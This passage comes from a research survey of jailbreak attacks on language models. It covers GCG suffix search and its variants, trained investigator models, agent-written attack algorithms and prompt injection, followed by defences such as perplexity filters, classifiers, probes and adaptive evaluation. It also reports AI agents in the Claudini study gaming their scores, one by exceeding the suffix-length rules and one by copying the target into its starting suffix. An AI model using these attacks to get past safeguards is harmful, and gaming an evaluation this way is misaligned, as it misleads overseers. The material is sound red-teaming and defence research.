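This is strong evidence that the reply guides this kind of search better, but it does not mean that GCG's target is almost useless. ECHO's edits must keep the request's main words or replace them with synonyms, so they may be unable to make "Sure" likely on a model as cautious as Llama-2, whereas GCG can use any tokens in its suffix. The test also used only "Sure, here is" as its target, without the repetition of the request that Zou and colleagues had added to keep the model on the subject.

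ECHO's headline success rates, between 75% and 89% on five models, count the best of 25 prompts for each request. With one prompt, it succeeded on 71.9% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B and 52.7% to Gemma-3-12B. Two people labelled 200 of the one-prompt answers without seeing the automatic scores, and their labels closely matched the classifier's. When Wu and colleagues tried prompts found on open models against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, only 10% of requests succeeded, even with 25 prompts each.

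### Changing the loss or the target

These attacks differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what helped. Ben-Tov and Sharif made a more controlled comparison on Google's Gemma-3-12B, using the same variant of GCG throughout and changing one part of the attack at a time. For each version, they made suffixes for 15 harmful requests, with three random starts each. They added each suffix to 100 other requests and averaged the harmfulness scores of the answers, so the result measured how universal the suffix was.

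New loss terms brought no consistent gain on this model. A loss adapted from attacks on image classifiers did slightly worse than the standard one. Interpretability research had linked successful suffixes to both attention and the refusal direction, but a term that encouraged the suffix to dominate attention also did slightly worse, and a term based on the refusal direction did only slightly better.

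Changing the target helped much more. Ben-Tov and Sharif replaced the usual affirmative prefix with the response of a jailbroken copy of Gemma-3-12B, and the median score rose by more than half. They saw a similar kind of gain whether they used the words of the copy's response or the probabilities it gave to each token.

Handwritten text helped even more. Starting the search from an existing handwritten jailbreak more than doubled the median, though results varied widely between runs. Putting the request inside a handwritten template brought every suffix above 60%, but most of that success came from the template, not the search.

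REINFORCE also changes the loss, but it produced large gains where other new losses had weak results. Those losses kept the usual target, while REINFORCE can optimize toward any harmful answer the model gives. A response from a jailbroken copy has a similar advantage as a target, because it is close to what the model itself might write and continues into real help. The two studies also measured different things, since Geisler and colleagues tested each suffix on the request they had made it for.

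### Success without an agreeable opening

An attack without a fixed prefix can still exploit shallow safety alignment, because every answer has an opening, and a prompt that gets the model past its usual refusal may not need to do anything more. Zhu and colleagues found evidence for this when they prefilled prefixes after simple handwritten prompts, without a searched suffix. The success rate correlated with that of GCG attacks aimed at the same prefixes, so part of a prefix's effect remains even without the suffix.

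Geisler and colleagues' results show that a harmful answer does not have to start with the words GCG normally targets. In a randomly chosen attack on Llama 3, the first harmful answer appeared in a random sample at step 7, and the model's greedy answer became harmful at step 17. The affirmative prefix became more likely up to that point, then less likely as the search moved toward other answers. The model's own words could still matter here, because any opening that avoids refusal might make further help more likely.

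That explanation is less convincing for ECHO, whose edits can remove words that would normally trigger a refusal. The model may comply because the reworded request seems less harmful, whether or not its safeguards are weaker later in the answer.

Some of the successful answers in Geisler and colleagues' experiments began with a refusal and then gave the harmful information. These attacks should have failed if the model's opening words decided the outcome, since Qi and colleagues had found that even a base model without safety training gave harmful answers only about 2% of the time after an inserted refusal. The attack prompt must therefore have continued to influence the model after the refusal, much as the suffixes in Ben-Tov and colleagues' tests increased compliance even after a prefilled agreement. Geisler and colleagues report that the model "sometimes" refused first and then complied,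 but they do not give a rate, so these answers could be a small part of the attack's success.

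## Searching for the same target by other means

We can also test what GCG's success depends on by keeping its target, the affirmative prefix, and replacing the search. If other searches make a model open with "Sure, here is" as well as GCG does, the success depends more on the target and the model under attack than on GCG's gradients or its odd-looking suffixes.

### Fourteen searches with the same compute

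Developers usually test new search methods on different models and with different amounts of computation, which makes their results hard to compare. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 methods under the same conditions on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B. Each method searched for 20-token suffixes for 15 harmful requests, with three random starts per request, making 45 runs on each model. Each run could use about as much computation as one original GCG run. All the methods used GCG's loss, with affirmative targets that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for the requests.

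For each request and start, the researchers ranked the methods from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss each reached, then averaged each method's ranks. If all the methods were equally good, each would average 7.5. The table shows GCG and three close relatives.

| Method | Mean rank | Uses the gradient | Candidates per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | about 3 | yes | 128 |
| MAC | about 3.5 | yes | 256 |
| GCG | about 4.5 | yes | 512 |
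| RAL | about 5 | no | 32 |

Under the statistical test used, two methods differ significantly only if their mean ranks are more than 1.48 apart (the critical difference). By this standard, PAL narrowly beat GCG, but MAC did not, and GCG and RAL were indistinguishable.

PAL and MAC are small modifications of GCG. MAC adds momentum, blending each new gradient with those from earlier steps so that the shortlists change less abruptly. PAL changes how the search samples candidates. It was designed for black-box models, with gradients taken from a second, open model, but in this test they came from the target model itself.

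GBDA, PEZ and two methods that build the suffix one token at a time ranked near the bottom. HotFlip was significantly worse than every other method.

The ranking was almost the same with a third of the compute (rank correlation 0.98) but much less similar with a thirtieth (0.58). Methods that build the suffix token by token looked better in very short runs because they lower the loss quickly and then stop improving. Several of the recent re-tests of GCG used budgets nearly this small, so they are a poor guide to which attack would be strongest in a full run.

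Ben-Tov and Sharif used settings close to the published ones and did not tune them for each model. Their results therefore compare the methods as researchers normally run them, not necessarily at their best.

### What the gradient contributes

RAL is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient, so only the candidates' exact losses guide its search. HotFlip chooses each swap using the gradient alone, without checking the exact loss. Since RAL matched GCG and HotFlip came last, the exact evaluations evidently matter more than the gradient.

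Random guessing can keep up with GCG, as an invented example shows. Suppose one random swap in 50 lowers the loss, and the search keeps its current suffix when no candidate is better. A step with 32 random candidates then has about a 48% chance of finding at least one improvement (1 − 0.98³²). A GCG step with 512 candidates will almost certainly find one, and probably a larger one, but it uses as much compute as 16 of the smaller steps, which would find seven or eight improvements on average. Within the compute limit, RAL could take around 8,000 steps to GCG's 500.

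The gradient seems to help, though a search can match GCG without it. RAL did so, but it also used a smaller batch than GCG, which may have made up for its random shortlists. PAL is a closer comparison because it uses a gradient and shares RAL's other changes to GCG, though it too used a larger batch than RAL. It ranked about two places better than RAL, which is more than the critical difference.

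Ben-Tov and Sharif call RAL a black-box method because it needs no access to the weights. But it needs the probability of every target token, including tokens the model would not have written itself, so someone who can only read a chatbot's answers could not run it. Random Search, another method in the comparison, originally required less access because it used only the probability of the first target token, such as "Sure".

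### Low loss and successful attacks

Methods that reached lower losses also tended to produce more successful jailbreaks. Ben-Tov and Sharif scored the models' answers with a classifier for harmful help and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between a method's success at lowering the loss and its average jailbreak score. The correlation was 0.96 when they instead measured how closely the answers matched the target text, so models did write something closer to the target when the loss was lower.

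The correlation is between the averages of 14 methods, not between individual suffixes, so it is compatible with the finding that suffixes with a low loss often fail. For example, one method might reach an average loss of 0.4 with half of its suffixes working, while another reaches 1.5 with a tenth working. The method with the lower average loss would succeed more often, but half of its suffixes would still fail. The 14 methods also ranged from very weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

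Methods that search in quite different ways succeed roughly in line with how probable they make the target. This correlation suggests that GCG's success is not due to some special property of the tokens it finds. We would expect it if the opening matters most, but it does not rule out other effects of the suffix, because a method that is better at producing the opening may also be better at weakening later refusals.

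### Many short searches or one long one

GCG follows a single suffix for 500 steps, so an unlucky early choice can affect the whole run. In *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026), Xiao, Wei and colleagues instead ran ten searches of 30 steps each, then continued the four most promising for 50 more steps each, for the same total of 500. The success rate of universal suffixes rose from 43.7% to 78.7% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and from 52.5% to 69.7% on average across seven other models.

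Besides broadening the search, Xiao and colleagues chose suffixes by a new rule that gives extra weight to the requests with the highest losses. The success rate on Llama-2 was 55.0% when they used this rule only to decide which searches to continue, and 65.2% when they used it only to pick the final suffix. Their prompts also told the model to start with the target string, so the suffix did not have to elicit that opening by itself.

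### A model trained to write the prompts

GCG starts a new search for every target. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) moved most of this work into training. They trained a language model, called an investigator, to read a target string and write a prompt that would make another model produce it. Both models were based on Llama-3.1-8B.

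The researchers first trained the investigator with supervised fine-tuning. Working backwards from an answer to a prompt is hard, but running a model on a prompt is easy, so they collected the target model's answers to prompts from WildChat, a large set of real conversations with chatbots. They then swapped each pair so that the investigator learned to predict the prompt from the answer. Given a pancake recipe, for example, it learned to write the kind of question that leads to one.

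This taught the investigator to write about the right subject, but its prompts seldom produced an exact target. The researchers next used direct preference optimization, a method developers also use in safety training. For each of 5,000 harmful targets, the investigator wrote several prompts, and the researchers compared how likely each prompt made the target model to produce the target. They then trained the investigator to favor the better prompts, and repeated the process for up to 15 rounds.

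After this stage, the investigator tended to use one strategy over and over, often simply asking the model to repeat the target. To find others, the researchers trained further versions with a penalty for prompts that earlier versions would have written:

reward = log P(target | prompt) − λ × log P(prompt | target, earlier investigators)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the target "Pancakes need two eggs.", an early investigator might ask the model to repeat that sentence. Once the penalty for this is large, a later investigator might write the first lines of a cooking lesson that the sentence would naturally continue.

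Li, Chowdhury and colleagues tested the investigators on 574 harmful strings and 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. For each target, the investigator wrote 25 prompts, and the researchers used the one that made the target most probable. When the investigator had only supervised fine-tuning, its prompts made the attacked model produce 2.6% of the strings exactly. Preference training raised this to 98.8%. On the harmful requests, the success rate rose from 42% to 100%, though another table in the paper gives 98%, a difference of one request.

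The paper compares these results with GCG's much lower 2023 success rates on Llama-2. The model and the selection of AdvBench items were different, so the comparison does not show how much better the investigator is. The investigator also trained on thousands of similar targets before the test, whereas GCG starts each search without any such training.

The near-perfect result on strings is less alarming because many of the prompts contained the string and asked the model to repeat it. A model that repeats a threat on request breaks its rules but gives the user no new help. The result on requests is stronger evidence of a jailbreak, though the researchers acknowledge that the GPT-4 judge that scored it sometimes counts failures as successes.

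In the tests on requests, the investigator's target differed slightly from GCG's. It was an opening such as "Sure, here is", but the investigator's training reward also included another model's judgment of whether the answer was really harmful. Part of the investigator's success may therefore come from learning which prompts lead to real help, as in attacks that reward the whole answer.

### Readable prompts

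The investigator's prompts are at most 128 tokens long and mostly in ordinary language. The investigator started as a language model trained to write like human users, and preference training limited how far it could move from that style in each round. GCG picks tokens only for their effect on the loss, so its suffixes usually look like nonsense and are easier to detect.

The difference in readability is one of degree. Some of the later investigators' prompts repeat phrases many times or contain garbled words, and too many rounds of preference training could make an investigator write gibberish, while GCG has sometimes found readable instructions.

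The investigators wrote readable prompts that used role-play, set strict rules about what the answer could contain, or told the model to begin with the affirmative target. People had already tried all of these by hand, so an effective search for the target may rediscover a familiar trick rather than find strange tokens.

Some of these tricks probably came from the training data. WildChat includes conversations in which people try to jailbreak chatbots, so the researchers trained another investigator on UltraChat, whose conversations were all written by a language model. The new investigator still succeeded on every request to Llama-3.1-8B. But transfer to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 26% to zero, and transfer to GPT-4o fell from 28% to zero in one setting and from 16% to 8% in another. Human-written jailbreaks apparently weren't needed to attack the model used in training, but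 they seem to have helped against other models.

### Search algorithms written by AI agents

An AI system can also improve the search algorithm. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave AI agents a library of 33 existing attacks, their results and a program for testing new ones within a fixed compute budget. Most experiments used Claude Opus 4.6. The agent read the earlier results, wrote a new search algorithm, ran it and used the outcome to plan the next version. It did not write suffixes itself, and the final tests used targets it had not seen.

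One experiment attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that checks whether a message breaks a safety policy. The experiment replaced the affirmative prefix with a target string that made the model skip its reasoning and give a verdict of "safe". The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

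The best existing method succeeded on 19 of these 40 requests (47.5%). The best algorithms from two separate agent runs succeeded on 30 (75%) and 32 (80%). The researchers picked the version with the highest success rate from each run of 100 iterations, which favours the agents somewhat, but this probably doesn't explain all of a lead as large as 13 requests.

In the other main experiment, the targets were strings of ten random tokens, and the prompt contained only a 15-token suffix. Random strings have no meaning for the search to exploit, so the task measures how well an algorithm can steer a model towards arbitrary text. Panfilov and colleagues also tuned the existing methods' settings automatically, with 100 trials per method. The table gives average losses on new random targets.

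| Search algorithm | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method without gradients | 8.66 | 8.43 | 9.97 | 14.76 | 10.76 | 10.51 |
| GCG | 4.15 | 3.55 | 1.78 | 5.04 | 7.62 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 3.05 | 2.72 | 1.68 | 3.55 | 5.32 | 3.26 |
| Best existing method, tuned | 3.16 | 2.01 | 1.86 | 3.27 | 2.24 | 2.51 |
| Claude's version 82 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 2.33 | 0.27 | 1.85 |

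Tuning alone brought GCG close to the best untuned method, which averaged 3.23, so many published improvements on GCG may come partly from better settings. Claude's algorithm tied with another of its versions for the lowest average and did very well on Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3. But it did slightly worse than ordinary GCG on Llama-2, even though the agent had used that model during development.

The four gradient-free methods in this test did far worse than GCG, which also qualifies what RAL suggests about gradients. RAL was not among them, so the two studies do not contradict each other, but dropping the gradient clearly isn't harmless for every method or target. Claude's version 82 relies on gradients even more than GCG does. It uses gradient descent in a continuous space and gradually turns the result into tokens. PEZ and GBDA also search in a continuous space and had done badly in both comparisons,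 but the weakness was in those methods, not in the general approach.

The new algorithms also worked on a practical task, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model is supposed to treat only as data. Meta-SecAlign is a family of models trained to resist this kind of attack. The algorithms had to make the model write the single word "Hacked" instead of following the user's harmless instruction. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the best algorithms from Claude and from another model, Kimi K2.6, succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best tuned existing method succeeded on 82%. The agents had developed these algorithms only on random strings and on other models.

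In both practical tests, producing the target was itself the goal. The tests show that better searches can force short, exact outputs even from models built to resist attack, but they don't show that a model would go on to help after an agreeable opening.

### What the agents did not invent

Panfilov and colleagues found no fundamentally new kind of attack among the agents' algorithms. Most of the progress came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. The more original ideas were ways to escape when a search got stuck, for example by changing a few tokens at random and resuming the search.

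The agents also depended heavily on the library. On the random strings used in development, Claude reached a loss of 0.12 with access to all 33 methods, but only 2.12 with just GCG and an internet connection. The researchers suspect that their set-up limited the agents' originality, because an agent could test an idea only by running a complete attack, while a human researcher would examine intermediate results. They regard the findings as a lower bound on what such agents can do, and argue that developers should test new defences against attacks designed this way. All the algorithms need access to the target model's weights.

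Sometimes the agents improved their scores without improving the search. In one run, Claude ran out of useful changes, then made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, tried many random starts and began new searches from its previous best suffix. These steps lowered the loss on the development request but did not help on new ones.

The suffix had room for all ten tokens of the random target, so GPT-5.5 copied the target into the starting suffix. This is similar to the investigators' trick of asking a model to repeat a string. Copying the target cut the loss on new random strings to 0.04, lower than any of Claude's algorithms did. But on Meta-SecAlign, GPT-5.5's algorithm did worse than the best tuned existing method.

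## Filters that read the prompt and the answer

Recovery training is meant to make the model itself refuse more reliably. A provider can also leave the model unchanged and use separate software to check the prompt, the answer or both. This software can block an exchange even when the model does not refuse.

### Perplexity filters

The first defences against GCG relied on how odd its suffixes look. Jain and colleagues tested several of them in 2023, mostly on models with about 7 billion parameters. Their figures are out of date, but they show what a prompt filter can and cannot do.

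Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens:

log(perplexity) = −(1/n) × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_n | x₁, …, x_n₋₁)]

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/5, the perplexity is 5. GCG's loss doesn't favour tokens that follow naturally from one another, so its suffixes have high perplexity. Suppose an eight-token request for a pancake recipe has a perplexity of 5, and each of the 20 suffix tokens has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is then about 1,140.

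A long prompt can hide the suffix because perplexity is an average. If the same suffix follows 500 ordinary tokens, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 6.7. Jain and colleagues therefore also tried a windowed filter, which computes perplexity over ten tokens at a time and flags the prompt if any window's perplexity is too high.

Jain and colleagues set each filter's threshold at the highest value found among the AdvBench requests, so that all of these requests passed when they had no suffix. With GCG suffixes added, the plain filter missed at most 1% of prompts on any of five models, and the windowed filter missed none. But the plain filter also flagged 6.3% of harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. With Guanaco, the windowed filter flagged 16%. The researchers considered dropping so many ordinary requests untenable, and suggested sending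 flagged prompts to other checks instead.

They also changed GCG's loss to reward low perplexity as well as the target. The two goals conflicted, and even the most successful variant got only 32% of its attacks past the windowed filter. This result was encouraging, but the test covered only one search method. Readable prompts, such as those that trained investigator models write, are much harder for a perplexity filter to detect.

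### Rewriting the prompt

A provider can also rewrite every prompt before the model reads it, hoping to keep the request but destroy the suffix. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the prompts. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Request alone | With GCG suffix | With suffix, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

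Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It helped little with Alpaca, which answered almost every harmful request even without the suffix. Alpaca answered slightly fewer after paraphrasing only because ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes refused, and Alpaca received the refusal as its prompt.

Rewording ordinary users' prompts lowered answer quality on AlpacaEval by roughly 10% to 15%. ChatGPT sometimes answered an instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information.

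Retokenisation is a milder change that splits some tokens into smaller ones without altering the characters. For example, "studying" might become "study" and "ing". Models can usually handle ordinary text split this way, but an attack suffix may depend on its exact tokens. At the best setting, the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. The models' AlpacaEval win rates fell by 6.8 and 4.3 percentage points respectively. The splitting also weakened refusal slightly, raising Vicuna's compliance with plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%.

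The researchers also tried training on harmful prompts written by people, because a single GCG suffix could take hours to make and they could not produce enough of them. GCG still succeeded on 95% of requests after the training, compared with 96% before.

### Classifiers that judge the answer as it appears

All of these filters act on the prompt, so they offer little protection against prefilling, where the request can be ordinary. Filters that act on the answer do not have this weakness.

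*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic with one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. The developers start with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. A language model writes requests and answers based on the rules, and the developers fine-tune smaller language models on these examples to recognise harmful content.

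After every token, the output classifier updates a score that estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the software stops the answer. In the pancake example, "Sure, here is a pancake recipe" might raise the score only slightly, while "Mix two eggs with" takes it over the threshold. The user keeps the words already sent, so the score has to rise early.

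This addresses shallow safety alignment directly, because the classifier judges the text itself, not how likely the model was to refuse at the start. It can stop a harmful answer whether the opening came from a suffix, a prefill or an unlucky random draw. It adds a third factor to the earlier decomposition:

P(user gets the answer) = P(prefix | context) × P(compliance | context, prefix) × P(no block | context, prefix, compliance)

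If an attack produces the prefix 90% of the time, the model complies after that prefix half the time, and the classifier misses 5% of the resulting answers, the user gets a complete answer in about 2% of attempts. However, an attacker could raise the 5% miss rate by looking for harmful answers that the classifier tends to miss.

Sharma and colleagues list GCG among the attacks that the output classifier mitigates, but their main tests used other jailbreaks, which sought information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all questions in the domain. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody submitted an attack that got the model to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype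 also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to offer to the public.

A later, practical version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to under 5% in automated tests on chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The increase in refusals was more noticeable on harmless chemistry questions. The evidence for this version was weaker because the thousands of hours of human attacks had targeted the prototype.

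On a sample of the attackers' prompts, the success rate was about 14% with safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The input classifier accounted for most of the reduction, but the output classifier still stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that remained.

### Reading both sides together

Some answers look harmless unless one also knows the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then checks the answer in small batches alongside the prompt. This was more robust but used 50% more compute, which they then reduced in two steps.

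They first put a small classifier in front of the large one. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without much harm, because an alarm only sends the exchange to the large classifier for a closer look. They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the guarded model's activations. The model has already computed these, so the probe adds almost no computation. It averages its score over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd token doesn't raise an alarm.

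Chua and colleagues found internal signals of harm in models that kept writing harmful answers, and a probe can also use these signals. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and blocking depends on a weighted average of the two scores.

The table compares the four systems. Compute is relative to the older pair of classifiers, not to the guarded model. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

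| System | Compute | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings and the low refusal rate are clear. The final system flagged one request in 2,000 during a month of real traffic, and some of those flags may have been correct. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 serious flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the test questions and payments changed between tests. Still, Cunningham and colleagues report that 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system produced no universal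 jailbreak.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call exchange classifiers "the primary production safeguard" in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They work at Anthropic, so this is partly a developer's view of its own product. Expert testers have nevertheless defeated deployed filters of this kind.

The classifiers in these tests also covered only the weapons topics. Most AdvBench requests are about other things, so the model's own refusals would still matter for them.

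### Defences that read the model's internal activity

Google has also deployed probes based on *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Averaging over a long prompt can hide a short harmful passage, much as it hides a suffix from a plain perplexity filter, so some of the paper's probes use the highest-scoring tokens instead. When a probe is unsure, a language model decides. This combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

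These probes read only the prompt, not the model's answer. Kramár and colleagues also say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker designs the attack around the defence.

JBShield's history shows how much an adaptive attack can change a result. This defence compares the model's activations at the end of the prompt with two patterns, one typical of harmful requests and one typical of jailbreaks. A second component adjusts the activations to steer the model towards a safe answer. JBShield's developers had reported that GCG-based attacks never succeeded against it on Llama-3-8B, even when they modified GCG to target the defence.

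In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) repeated the test with their own modification. Ordinary GCG did not get past JBShield here either. A search designed with full knowledge of the defence succeeded in up to 53.4% of cases against the detector and 30.7% against the version that also adjusts activations. These percentages leave out requests for which the search produced no suffix. Out of all 100 requests, the attack worked on 47 and 27 respectively. Recalibrating the detector on more or fewer examples did not fix the problem.

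The original test was called adaptive, but that label alone guarantees little. Its developers did not describe their modified loss in detail, which made it hard for others to judge how strong the attack was.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that measures how strongly the activations line up with the refusal direction at three layers and five token positions. It flags prompts whose 15 values look unlike those of ordinary requests, whether harmless or harmful. It caught all 164 prompts from their attack on JBShield. When they designed new attacks against it, the best succeeded on 7% of requests and needed 13 times as many search steps.

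That is a large improvement, but the people who built the defence also chose the attacks, as JBShield's developers had. The threshold allowed false alarms on about 5% of harmless prompts, a hundred times the share of traffic that Anthropic's final system refused. The replacement detected only 88% of ordinary GCG prompts, compared with JBShield's 98%. All the tests used Llama-3-8B.

### Why old suffixes are a weak test

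Researchers often test a defence by collecting GCG suffixes that work on an undefended model and counting how many still work. This test is easy to pass because the search fitted each suffix to one version of the model and its prompt, so almost any change may break it. Suppose a billion suffixes would make the undefended pancake model give a recipe, and a defence stops all but a million of them. A test with 100 of the original billion would probably find no successes, although a million would remain for a new search to find.

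Running a new GCG search, as Qi and colleagues did after recovery training, is better but can still be too weak. If a filter also checks the prompt, GCG's loss doesn't measure whether a suffix would pass, so the search may fail even when suitable suffixes exist.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, including circuit breakers and Meta-SecAlign, using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, while most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The researchers checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks had not merely fooled the scoring.

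They also consider gradient-based searches for text unreliable and generally recommend other automated methods. A defence that survives a well-adapted version of GCG may therefore still fail against another attack. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, including ones where the fixed attacks had always failed.

The remaining disagreement is about how much the attacker's effort should count. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power to test whether a defence could be broken at all. They argue that a defence is not secure if an attacker can break it in a day on a cluster of ordinary hardware. Jain and colleagues had argued in 2023 that a defence is valuable if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs, and that real attackers usually cannot see the filter's weights.

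The right standard depends on the harm. If one successful answer is enough to do damage, a day's computing is a small obstacle. Delay and expense matter more when an attacker needs reliable answers to a long series of questions, especially if the provider can watch for repeated attempts. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also recorded how long their attackers took, which was 30 hours for the one serious flaw found in their final system.
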